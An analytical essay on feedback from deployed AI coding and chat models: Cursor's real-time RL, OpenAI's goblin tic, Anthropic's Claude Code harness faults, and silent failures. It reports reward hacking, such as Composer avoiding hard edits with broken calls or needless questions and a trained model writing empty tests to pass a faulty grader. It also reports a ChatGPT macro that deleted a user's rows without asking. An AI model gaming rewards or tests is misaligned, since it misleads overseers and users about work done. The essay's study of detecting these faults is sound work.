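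That condition assumes most of what the argument is meant to prove. Both exploits arose because the reward did not capture what users wanted. Broken tool calls may have annoyed users, but their annoyance couldn't lower the reward while Cursor was discarding those examples. When the model asked a question instead of editing, users had no bad edit to reject. Both behaviours spread because they scored better than an honest attempt, so nothing in the reward showed that there was a problem.

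Cursor caught the second exploit by monitoring how often Composer edited code. The falling edit rate was useful evidence from real use, but Cursor had to be tracking it and to recognise the fall as a fault, since fewer edits could also have meant that Composer was being more careful.

Monitoring also catches hacks in simulated training, which involves no users. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the model began writing long chains of reasoning in code comments, or stopped using any tool except the terminal. Cursor noticed such habits and added rewards to discourage them. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how Cursor used AI monitoring tools to find cleverer tricks while training a later model. In one case, the model had to rebuild a deleted feature and recovered part of the answer from a leftover cache file.

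Real users have an advantage over simulations because they can react to faults that nobody thought to test for, but they have to notice those faults soon. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so code that works at first and fails two months later can earn a full reward. At one checkpoint every five hours, Cursor could have released nearly 290 more checkpoints by the time the code fails.

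### Checking whether a fix moved the exploit

Broken calls and needless questions both let Composer avoid an attempt that would probably fail. Penalising broken calls would leave the incentive to avoid such attempts in place, and the model could ask questions or make trivial edits instead. Cursor doesn't say whether one exploit led to the other, or which came first.

Cursor could check whether a fix worked by measuring the share of all requests, including those where Composer made no edit, that end with a working change the user wanted. If broken calls became rarer but this share didn't rise, Composer may have found another way to avoid hard tasks, or it may now be attempting them and failing. Engineers could tell which by reading a random sample of the conversations, as long as Cursor kept their verdicts out of training and release decisions.

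Cursor's existing checks cover part of this. Jain (2026) says in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that the company tracks several signals and looks for consistent movement across them. This would expose a trick that improved one signal and damaged another, but it could miss needless questions, which can improve both persistence and latency. Heule and Katz describe alerts for unusual rates of tool errors, with a separate baseline for each tool and model. These should catch a sudden rise in broken calls, but they might miss a slow rise if the baseline moved with each new checkpoint.

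The *Composer 2 Technical Report* also lists one evaluation of how the model handles ambiguous prompts and another of whether it avoids editing when the user only asked a question. A model that always asked for clarification might do well on both, but it would do poorly on clear but difficult requests, and CursorBench probably contains some.

Cursor could use its existing tool, Cursor Blame, to investigate defects that appear later. Jain explains that the tool traces finished code back to the request that produced it, which helps the company build new test tasks. With users' permission, Cursor could also follow a random sample of Composer's code for several months and count how often programmers had to repair or revert it. Some users would need to stay on an older checkpoint for comparison.

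Satisfaction ratings would be quicker to collect. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) proposes PULSE, a method that collects ratings from users of coding agents and trains a model to predict the missing ratings. Cursor could use such ratings to check its reward if it kept them out of training, although a satisfied user may still have accepted code with a hidden fault.

Keeping a measure out of training also takes care. Cursor reports in *Introducing Grok 4.5* that an old copy of its own code accidentally entered the model's training data. Many CursorBench tasks come from the same code, which gave the model an unfair advantage on the test, so Cursor left the score out of its published comparison.

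### Longer tasks and later models

Coding agents increasingly work in the background for hours before a user checks the result. Jackson and colleagues expect this to make feedback rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a complete job instead of a single edit. It could also weaken the incentive to avoid hard tasks, because a reward for finished work would count it as a failure if an agent returned after three hours with only a needless question.

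But longer tasks make the training cycle harder to run. If a job takes six hours, a five-hour cycle ends before the user has seen the result. Cursor would have to wait longer or learn from work done by an older checkpoint. Cassano expects the interval between updates to grow.

A single verdict on a long job also gives little information about which step went wrong. In an example from Cursor, Composer 2.5 calls a tool that doesn't exist, receives an error and then makes hundreds of valid calls, so the one mistake barely affects the final reward. Cursor inserts a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and sees how the hint changes the model's choice. It then trains the model to make the better choice without the hint. This corrects the exact step, but somebody or something must first decide that the step was a mistake, so the model learns from that judgement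 and not from the user's verdict on the finished job.

Cursor has published little evidence of how users have fared with the models released since Composer 1.5. In its technical report for Composer 2, Cursor reports a CursorBench score of 61.3 per cent, up from 44.2 for Composer 1.5, and results on two public benchmarks. Composer 2.5 came out in May 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). In the announcement, Cursor says existing benchmarks don't capture the model's communication style well, but it gives no A/B results.

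SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August (Cursor, 2026). Cursor had trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceX's AI division on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of how programmers work with agents. The model's announcement, *Grok 4.5 is now available!*, describes RL on specially built problems and doesn't mention real-time RL. Cursor also promised a new version of Composer soon. With that release, it could publish edit rates and later defects alongside the share of edits that users keep.

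## The goblin habit in ChatGPT and the reward that caused it

From GPT-5.1 onwards, ChatGPT's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes examples from users, such as "because ovens are filthy little goblins". The habit did little harm, but OpenAI took months to trace it to a reward, and by then GPT-5.5 was already in training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives most of the dates.

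| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complain that ChatGPT is overfamiliar. OpenAI checks its verbal tics and finds that use of "goblin" has risen by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. |
| By March 2026 | GPT-5.4 brings a larger rise. OpenAI investigates again and finds a link to a ChatGPT personality called "Nerdy". |
| Mid-March 2026 | OpenAI retires the Nerdy personality. |
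| Late April 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5, with an instruction in its coding agent Codex not to mention goblins. |
| 28 April 2026 | Wired reports on the instruction. |
| 29 April 2026 | OpenAI publishes its explanation. |

The complaints in November were about the model's tone. OpenAI counted goblins only because a safety researcher had come across a few and asked colleagues to include them in the check. The result didn't seem alarming, and a percentage rise in a rare word can be small in absolute terms, like the rise in hearts in Meta's test. (OpenAI hasn't published the actual rates.)

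OpenAI doesn't say when it found the cause. If the discovery led it to retire Nerdy, the discovery came roughly four months after the first count. OpenAI seems to have spent little of that time investigating, since it describes no further work until GPT-5.4 made the habit more obvious.

### Tracing the word to a reward

The second investigation started with production traffic, meaning users' real requests and the model's replies. When users chose Nerdy, a system prompt told the model to be a playful, "unapologetically nerdy" mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin". Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

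OpenAI reasoned that a trend picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly. But the concentration alone didn't prove that training was responsible, because the prompt asked for playful language and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games. OpenAI suspected training because "goblin" had become more common from one model to the next.

OpenAI then used Codex to examine outputs the model produced during RL. Codex compared the scores of outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with those of outputs from the same task that contained neither word, so a difference in the tasks couldn't explain a difference in the scores. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to give higher scores to outputs with either word in 76.2 per cent of the datasets that OpenAI audited. If it had no tendency either way, the figure should have been near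 50 per cent. OpenAI doesn't report how many datasets it audited or how much higher the scores were, so it's hard to tell how strongly the reward pushed the model towards goblins.

The comparison also doesn't show whether the reward favoured the words themselves, because outputs with goblins may have been more playful in other ways too. OpenAI could have replaced "goblin" with an ordinary word and scored the same output again, but it doesn't report such a test. The answer would matter more for redesigning the reward than for explaining the habit, because RL makes everything in a high-scoring output more likely, including words that didn't raise the score. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes an extreme case in another developer's language model. Short bursts of gibberish, unrelated to the preceding text, sometimes interrupted the model's reasoning, and they tended to be self-reinforcing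 when they occurred in successful attempts.

### How the habit spread

A third of the goblin mentions appeared outside Nerdy, although the Nerdy reward applied only to outputs produced under the Nerdy prompt. The model uses the same weights under every system prompt, so training under one prompt can alter replies under all the others. To check for this, OpenAI tracked the creature words during training, both with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions per 1,000 replies rose from 20 to 60 with the prompt, they might rise from 0.3 to 0.9 without it. Most of ChatGPT's replies came from outside Nerdy, so even that small rise could add many mentions.

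The habit could also spread through reused outputs. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to imitate example replies, and some of OpenAI's examples came from its own models. After the reward made mentions of goblins more common, some replies containing them became SFT examples, which made the model even more likely to mention them. If a developer reuses such a reply without its original prompt, the next model learns to mention goblins in ordinary conversation. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's SFT data. It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics.

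Removing the reward alone would have left those examples in place, so OpenAI also filtered creature words out of its training data. A filter that looks only for words can also remove good replies. Most uses of "frog", for example, turned out to be legitimate. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures that would help here: the share of replies that contain a phrase, and the share in which a human annotator judges the phrase unwarranted. For "frog", the second share would be far lower than the first.

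### How far the evidence supports OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from Nerdy training to the rest of ChatGPT. The parallel rises support this, but they could also have had a common cause, such as SFT data that already contained goblins or some other reward for lively prose.

As with the GPT-4o update, OpenAI reports no training run with the suspected reward removed. If goblins appeared less often in the output of a model trained without the reward than in that of an otherwise identical model trained with it, even without the Nerdy prompt, the reward would be responsible for the difference. OpenAI could have tried a short run on a small model, which would have cost much less than repeating GPT-5.4's training.

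The changes after March don't show what caused the habit. Mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4 when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, but Nerdy had produced two thirds of them, so a fall was likely whatever had taught the model to use the word. GPT-5.5 never launched with Nerdy and still mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had. By then the habit clearly didn't depend on the Nerdy prompt, but the increase could have come from the reward, the reused data or both.

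The closest thing to a controlled test comes from outside OpenAI, and it shows that a trained habit can stay almost entirely confined to the system prompt used in training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to teach small open models to mention goblins under one system prompt, then tested them under others. Averaged over three training prompts, the models mentioned goblins in 63.8 per cent of replies under the training prompt and in 0.4 per cent under other prompts.

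The result changed when the researchers first taught the habit with no system prompt and then continued training under a specific one. The habit's rate was then 72.8 per cent under that prompt and 68.0 per cent under the others. The rate under the other prompts had been 46.4 per cent after the first stage, so the second stage raised it by about 22 points without training on those prompts. This suggests that the effect of Nerdy training would spread more easily if reused data had already made goblins part of the model's default behaviour.

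These models learned by imitation, whereas OpenAI's explanation begins with RL. Zhao and colleagues also used RL to train a model on coding problems with a faulty grader, which the model could satisfy by writing its own empty test. After training, the model cheated in 49.8 per cent of its answers under the training prompt and 41.8 per cent with no system prompt. Behaviour learned through RL can therefore spread beyond the training prompt without a separate SFT stage, at least when that prompt is a fairly generic one about programming.

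OpenAI's explanation is probably right in outline, because the company found a reward that favoured the words in the same setting where they were most common, and the experiments show that such habits can spread. It is still unknown how much of the spread came from the reward and how much from reused data.

### The timing condition

A deployment outcome can shape the next model only if the developer diagnoses its cause before finalising that model's training data and rewards. The date of the first complaint matters less, because a developer can't tell from a complaint about tone which reward to remove.

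OpenAI missed this deadline with GPT-5.5. It had noticed the rise in goblins in November, but it began training the model before it found the cause. A fuller investigation in November might have found the cause in time, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed when the training began. The deadline depends partly on cost, since a developer can change a reward in the middle of training or start again, but few would do that to a major model to remove a goblin habit.

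As a lasting fix, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, which could help models that came after GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.5 itself, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt as a stopgap, because employees testing the model in Codex had noticed the goblins immediately. Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins* reproduces the instruction, which begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" and makes an exception for creatures clearly relevant to the request. Naming the whole category makes it harder for the model to switch from goblins to another animal.

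The instruction left the model's weights unchanged, and OpenAI published a command for running Codex without it. It also had no effect on people who used GPT-5.5 through other software. Gizmodo describes a Google employee's chat logs that seem to show an agent built on GPT-5.5 using "goblin" several times in one day. LM Arena, the site where visitors compare models, had no instruction against goblins. It plotted creature words in replies from successive GPT models and confirmed the rise, according to *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

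A stopgap like this might not be enough for a more serious fault. The cheating model that Zhao and colleagues trained still cheated in 53.6 per cent of its answers when prompted not to.

### Faults without a word to count

*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* also describes about an hour of attempts to provoke the habit in models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. When asked what they would want to discuss about fantasy and adventure, neither GPT-5.4 nor GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins in ten replies each. Asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times. The article presented these results as evidence against a cause in training, shortly before OpenAI published its account of how training caused the habit.

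Ten replies to each prompt were too few to reveal a rare habit, and one-word answers were too short for a metaphor. Production traffic was better evidence because it contained a huge number of ordinary conversations, and OpenAI could search all of them for a particular word.

Every stage of OpenAI's diagnosis depended on that search, from the first count to the check of GPT-5.5's SFT data. But there is no single word to search for to find overfamiliarity, the fault users had originally complained about, or calculator hacking, another fault first seen with GPT-5.1. OpenAI explains where the goblins came from but doesn't say whether the same reward had made the model overfamiliar.

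To trace overfamiliarity in the same way, OpenAI would need people or an AI judge to label replies, and labelling mistakes could hide the pattern. Suppose a fault appears in 5 per cent of Nerdy replies and is 78 times rarer elsewhere, so that Nerdy accounts for two-thirds of cases, as it did with the goblins. If a judge catches every case but also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the good replies, Nerdy's share of the flagged replies falls to about 8 per cent. That is still more than its 2.5 per cent of traffic, so a large sample would reveal the difference, but investigators would be less likely to notice it or think it important. They could improve the estimate by having people check a random sample of flagged and unflagged replies from each personality.

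Comparing RL outputs would be harder too. If neither the judge nor the reward model can tell overfamiliarity from friendliness, their ratings may agree even though both miss the fault. Investigators could instead write pairs of replies that differ only in how familiar they are, and check which ones the reward model scores higher. That would test a suspected cause directly, but someone would first have to describe the fault well enough to write the pairs.

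Developers may be able to prevent some faults that they can't recognise. Zhao and colleagues repeated their coding experiment with an added penalty whenever the model's behaviour without a system prompt moved away from the original model's. Cheating under the training prompt fell from 49.8 to 0.2 per cent, while accuracy was 44.2 per cent, close to the 45.4 per cent from ordinary RL. The penalty doesn't require a list of known exploits. But it relies on the original model being free of the fault, so it would have helped little once goblins had entered the SFT data. It might also hinder changes that a developer wants to make to the model's ordinary behaviour.

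### Whether the habit survives in later models

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a count of creature words for any model after GPT-5.5. Its developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, warns that GPT-6 Astra "may use recurring phrases across sessions" and suggests a prompt to suppress some of them. The prompt lists "delve", "Bottom Line:" and several other stock expressions, but no creatures. This omission is weak evidence that goblins are no longer a prominent problem, since the list is only a starting point for developers who want plainer writing.

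Wu and colleagues reviewed research and public discussion up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of verbal habits in the newest models. One user complained that Astra's dense wording took more effort to read. Users may have stopped reporting goblins because the repair worked, or because they had tired of the joke. Arena could help show which by extending its plot to the GPT-6 models, provided it adjusted for reply length and for changes in what its visitors ask.

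## Complaints about Claude Code, and the faults users do not report

OpenAI could remove the goblin habit by changing the training that caused it. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become careless and forgetful. Its work had got worse, but the model's trained weights had not changed. Anthropic found the causes in the software around the model.

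Programmers call this software the harness. It supplies the system prompt and conversation history, sets how much the model reasons, and runs its tool calls. Users see only the combined result of the model's weights and the harness, so they can describe a fault accurately without showing developers which of the two to change.

### Three changes to the harness

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which appeared on 23 April, describes three separate causes.

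| Change | In force | Models affected | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Less intelligent work |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Instruction to be brief | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

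The effort setting controls how long the model thinks. More thinking usually improves the result, but it takes longer and uses more of the customer's allowance. On the high setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen, so Anthropic made medium the default. Its own tests had shown that medium gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic announced the change inside the product and later made the setting easier to find, but most users kept the default. Anthropic knew in advance that quality would drop, and learned from complaints how much users minded.

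Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, which gives the model a record of why it made earlier edits. Anthropic wanted to make it cheaper to resume a session after a break of more than an hour by deleting the old reasoning once. Because of a bug, the software deleted it again on every later turn and kept only the latest block. If a user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step disappeared. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Anthropic believes the bug also made usage limits run out faster, because the system could no longer reuse its stored copy of the conversation.

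Anthropic added the instruction to be brief because Opus 4.7 tends to write at length. It limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Like OpenAI's instruction about goblins, it used the prompt to counter behaviour the model had learned in training. Several weeks of internal tests showed no loss of quality. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a drop of 3 per cent. Anthropic doesn't name that evaluation or report how large the drop was on the others.

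### Why the complaints seemed to conflict

A programmer who kept the default settings and left a session open over lunch in early April was exposed to two faults at once. Another who had chosen high effort and never took a long break would have noticed nothing until 16 April. People who used the same models through Anthropic's API, with their own software, avoided all three faults. The dates also made the faults harder to identify. None was active between 10 and 16 April, and the instruction to be brief arrived on the same day as Opus 4.7, so anyone who disliked the results that week could easily have blamed the new model.

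Partial explanations also did not fit every user's experience. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a Microsoft research manager who had set effort to the maximum and still found Claude Code sloppy and repetitive. A lower default effort setting couldn't have caused that, but the deleted reasoning might have.

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, tried to measure the decline by analysing 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). She found that Claude had moved from reading files before editing them to editing straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower.

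Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, disputed part of this on the forum Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny. He explained that Anthropic had stopped showing users the model's reasoning. The stored transcripts no longer contained it either, so an analysis of them could find less reasoning even if the model was reasoning as much as before. In response to Laurenzo's finding that reasoning had fallen by about 67 per cent by late February, before any of the three faults began, Cherny accepted that adaptive thinking would have had an effect. Anthropic had introduced this feature, which lets the model choose how long to reason, on 9 February.

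Laurenzo's record of tool calls is better evidence than her measure of reasoning, because hiding the reasoning doesn't change which files Claude reads. But the shift she found began in late February, so the three faults can't explain all of it. Adaptive thinking may have contributed, or her projects may have changed.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Anthropic began investigating the reports in early March but at first couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of Claude Code initially reproduced the problems, whereas anyone could reproduce the flattery that users had complained about in GPT-4o.

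Many employees used a test version of Claude Code instead of the public one. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers, and the other changed how reasoning appeared on screen and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so an automated test that ran without a pause would never trigger it. The bug passed human and automated reviews, as well as several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

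Anthropic later ran its code-review tool on the faulty changes. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. This suggests that a better reviewer could have caught the bug before release, although Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the tool raises on sound code. The company credits users with making the diagnosis possible, particularly those who sent reports through the product or posted examples that engineers could reproduce.

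### Whether the weights were to blame

The best evidence that the weights were not to blame is Anthropic's statement that the API, which served the same models without Claude Code's harness, was unaffected. A fault in the weights would have affected the API too. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, also concludes that the complaints reflected real problems and that the models were not at fault, but his post relies on Anthropic's account.

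Some users distrusted that account because the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports widespread speculation that Anthropic was short of computing power and had cut quality to save it. Anthropic denies degrading its models on purpose. The dispute is about why it lowered the default effort, and the model's weights could have stayed the same under either motive.

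Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52 per cent of coding tasks, compared with 51 per cent for Opus 4.1 and 50 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. These figures are nearly equal and come from three different models, so they can't show whether Claude Code got worse between March and April.

The API was not a reliable comparison in an earlier case. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults from August and September 2025 in the servers that run the models. One fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4 from 5 August, but a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers raised this to 16 per cent in the worst hour of 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a run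 of bad replies while others had none. About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code in that period had at least one misdirected message.

Another fault inserted Thai or Chinese characters into some English replies. It didn't affect customers who reached Claude through Amazon or Google, so Anthropic could again compare identical weights on different systems. Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that complaints of declining quality often turn out to be unfounded, so a developer has some reason to doubt them until it finds such a comparison.

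An investigation may also find no single cause. OpenAI examined complaints that its coding agent Codex had deteriorated and found no conclusive evidence of a large fault (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*). The Codex team instead blamed several small faults and gradual shifts in behaviour. New features had encouraged some of these shifts.

A developer that trains on users' reactions, as Cursor does, would harm its model by mistaking a harness fault for a learned one. While Anthropic's bug was active, such a developer would have penalised the model for forgetting reasons that the harness had deleted. The model might have learned to repeat its reasoning in every message, which would annoy users after engineers had fixed the bug.

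### From a failure to a report

Claude Code's users noticed that something was wrong. One of them, quoted by InfoQ, pointed out that a person working with the agent can see a drop in quality and correct it, but in an automated process the drop goes unnoticed until "3 tasks downstream".

Silent failures seem to be common in ordinary conversation too. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. In 79 per cent of the failures they found, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) reproduces their definitions of several types of silent failure. In one, the "Confidence Trap", the chatbot gives false information with unwarranted certainty and the user accepts it. In another, the user stops replying.

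Potts and Sudhof then replaced the original 2024 replies with replies from three newer models. The new replies contained far fewer failures, but the vast majority were still invisible. No real user had reacted to these replies, so the finding that most failures were invisible must rest on a judgement about how people would have responded.

A failure reaches the developer as a complaint only if the user notices it, attributes it to the model and takes the trouble to report it. The expected number of reports is therefore:

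reports = failures × P(noticed) × P(attributed, if noticed) × P(reported, if attributed)

Users may not report a fault because they blame themselves for it. Nolan quotes Muratcan Koylan, an engineer at Sully.ai, who said the response to complaints about Claude Code made people question the quality of their own work.

The next table compares two hypothetical faults in a model that writes spreadsheets. One produces a wrong total that looks plausible, and the other fills a cell with foreign characters.

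| Per million replies | Wrong total | Foreign characters |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 2,000 | 100 |
| Noticed | 100 (5%) | 100 (100%) |
| Attributed to the model | 40 (40%) | 90 (90%) |
| Reported | 2 (5%) | 9 (10%) |

The wrong total is 20 times as common as the foreign characters and probably more harmful, but it produces fewer than a quarter as many reports. A developer who ranked faults by number of complaints would fix the foreign characters first.

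The percentages can also change when the failure rate doesn't. If a widely shared article persuades people that the model has got worse, more of them will blame it for their errors and report it. Doubling the last two percentages for the wrong total would raise the number of reports from two to eight, with no extra failures.

Ratings have the same weakness. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system whose ratings suggested that users were satisfied 34 per cent of the time, although the corrected estimate was 83 per cent. Fairly ordinary behaviour could produce a gap that large. Suppose that 83 per cent of 10,000 users are satisfied, and that 1 per cent of the satisfied users leave a thumbs-up while 9.5 per cent of the dissatisfied users leave a thumbs-down. The developer receives 83 positive ratings and about 162 negative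 ones, so 34 per cent are positive.

The developer would receive the same ratings if only 34 per cent of users were satisfied and everyone was equally likely to leave a rating. The two counts can't determine three unknowns: the share of satisfied users, the response rate of the satisfied and the response rate of the dissatisfied. Morandi and Viswanathan therefore add an assumption about typical response rates. In tests on public data with simulated ratings, their estimates were off by 4 to 13 percentage points. Versions that used the ratings with only weak assumptions were off by 22 to 33 points.

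They suggest that a company can base this assumption on how often users give a thumbs-up and how far thumbs-down ratings outnumber thumbs-up ones. But as the example shows, both figures depend on people's willingness to respond as well as on quality. The assumption would be more reliable if the company checked some unrated conversations.

### Looking for signs of trouble in conversations

OpenAI has tried to find faults that users don't formally report. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used reasoning models to search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood had worsened. The search covered only users whose settings allowed OpenAI to use their data. The models then assessed whether something ChatGPT did might have caused the change, and grouped similar faults. Conversations in which the mood worsened were about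 twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave.

In one conversation, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete data under certain conditions. The request didn't specify whether to clear particular cells or remove whole rows. ChatGPT wrote one that removed whole rows, without asking which the user meant or suggesting a backup. The user ran it, then returned surprised and annoyed that it had deleted all their data. Sheahan notes that the fault would have been hard to detect without that message. If the user had closed the window in anger or hadn't noticed the missing rows, the conversation would have looked like a success.

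The system found another case partly by luck. A user asked ChatGPT to rewrite a message pleading with someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. ChatGPT warned against asking for money but then helped. The system picked out the conversation because it treated the pleas as signs of the user's own distress. It might have missed a calmly worded request, since the user got what they wanted and any harm would have fallen on somebody else.

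Sheahan doesn't give the underlying rates, which determine how many of the violations a search like this can find. Suppose users' moods worsen in 5,000 of 100,000 conversations, and violations occur in 2 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the rest. Searching only those 5,000 conversations would find at most 100 violations and miss the other 950.

Even the twofold difference may be partly an artefact. A judge can spot a destructive macro more easily when the user has complained about it, so it may find a larger share of the violations in conversations that went badly. Long conversations also leave more room for both a violation and a change of mood. Sheahan doesn't report a comparison between conversations of similar length and topic.

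OpenAI also compared judges on a test set that human experts had labelled. The judges rated the severity of each fault from 0 to 7, and OpenAI measured their overall accuracy with the F1 score, which falls if a judge raises false alarms or misses real faults. GPT-5 did better than o3, an earlier reasoning model, and o3 did better than its predecessor, o1. Most of the improvement in F1 came from missing fewer faults.

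The test set contained a larger share of problem cases than real traffic does, and some came from testers who were trying to provoke bad behaviour. This mix makes it easier to compare judges but doesn't show how reliable their flags would be in deployment. For example, if a judge catches 80 per cent of faults and wrongly flags 5 per cent of good conversations, about 94 per cent of its flags would be correct when half the conversations contain a fault, but only about 14 per cent would be correct when 1 per cent do.

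Sheahan says the judges found some faults that users seemed not to have noticed. But the search leaves out users whose mood never worsens, however serious the fault. Sharma and colleagues compared ratings of Claude and found that some such users are pleased with a harmful reply.

### The selective labels problem

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes a similar difficulty that statisticians have studied in decisions about bail and loans. A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge grants bail. If a model would have released someone whom the judge detained, nobody can check whether the model was right. The labels are selective because an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes.

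D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls the same problem from his work with a lender. He could check the AI system when it rejected an applicant whom a loan officer had approved, because there was a record of whether the borrower repaid, but not when it approved someone the officer had rejected, because there had been no loan.

Without further assumptions, the evaluator can only set lower and upper limits on the fault rate, by supposing that all the missing outcomes were good or that all were bad. For complaints, these limits are so far apart that they are nearly useless. If 1 per cent of conversations receive feedback and 30 per cent of those contain a fault, anywhere from 0.3 to 99.3 per cent of all conversations could contain one.

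Lakkaraju and colleagues narrow the gap with a method called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. They start with the defendants whom a lenient judge released, since those outcomes are known. They then use the model to select which of these defendants to detain, until its detention rate matches that of a stricter judge, and compare how often the remaining defendants and those the stricter judge released fail to appear. A chatbot developer might use people who rate nearly every reply in place of the lenient judges. But comparing judges works only if they receive similar cases, whereas users choose their own tasks, and people who rate nearly every reply may use a chatbot differently from everyone else.

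A chatbot developer can usually still examine a conversation that nobody complained about, because it left a record, whereas a court can't observe whether a detained defendant would have missed trial. Medicine is a closer parallel. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that doctors reserve a definitive test for selected patients, which distorts estimates of how accurate a diagnosis is. Researchers can reduce the distortion by testing a random sample of the remaining patients.

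Privacy rules can further narrow which conversations get labelled. Anthropic restricts its engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users haven't reported as feedback. It says this slowed its 2025 investigation because engineers couldn't examine the exchanges they needed to reproduce the faults.

### Separating the explanations

A fixed model version helps to separate learned behaviour from faults in the harness. Anthropic says it doesn't change a released model's weights without changing the version number, so engineers can run the same weights with an old and a new harness, or old and new weights with the same harness. Anthropic did something like this with the instruction to be brief. The evaluation score fell by 3 per cent with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so the new model couldn't have been the sole cause. Such tests can find a fault only if they include the conditions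 in which it appears, such as an hour's break in a session.

A staggered rollout gives a change to randomly chosen groups of users at different times. Suppose complaints per 10,000 users rise from 20 to 60 in the group that has a new harness, and from 20 to 40 in the group still waiting for it. Something else, such as bad publicity, probably caused half the increase in the first group. Comparing only that group's complaints before and after the change would wrongly attribute the whole increase to the harness. Anthropic's three changes also reached different people at different times, but not at random. People who leave sessions idle for an hour, for example, may do different work from those who don't. Anthropic has since promised gradual rollouts and trial periods for any change that might reduce the model's intelligence.

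Comparing complaints between groups won't reveal a fault that neither group notices. To find such faults, the developer needs to audit a random sample of conversations that drew no complaint, with consent or suitable privacy protection. If reviewers found faults in 40 of 2,000 such conversations, the true rate would probably lie between 1.4 and 2.7 per cent. OpenAI could make these audits cheaper by running its judges on a random sample of conversations in which the user stayed content and having people check some of the verdicts.

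Reading may not be enough, because the destructive macro might have looked reasonable until somebody ran it. Auditors would need to run the code on a copy of the spreadsheet, or ask the user a week later whether it had worked. A week may be too short for software that other people will maintain.

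## AI-written code after it passes its tests

Programmers keep a longer record of their software than most chatbot users keep of their conversations. They store every version of the code in a repository, and they usually propose a change as a pull request, which colleagues can review before a maintainer merges it into the main version. Researchers can therefore track a change written by an AI model for months afterward.

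A change faces four checks, each usually slower than the one before.

| Check | What it adds | Rough time needed |
|---|---|---|
| The tests pass | The code gives the right answers on chosen inputs | Seconds to hours |
| A maintainer merges it | Somebody thinks it solves the problem and belongs in the project | Minutes to days |
| Nobody reverts it | It has caused no trouble bad enough to make someone undo it | Days to weeks |
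| It causes no defect in production | It works for real users, on inputs nobody tested | Months or years |

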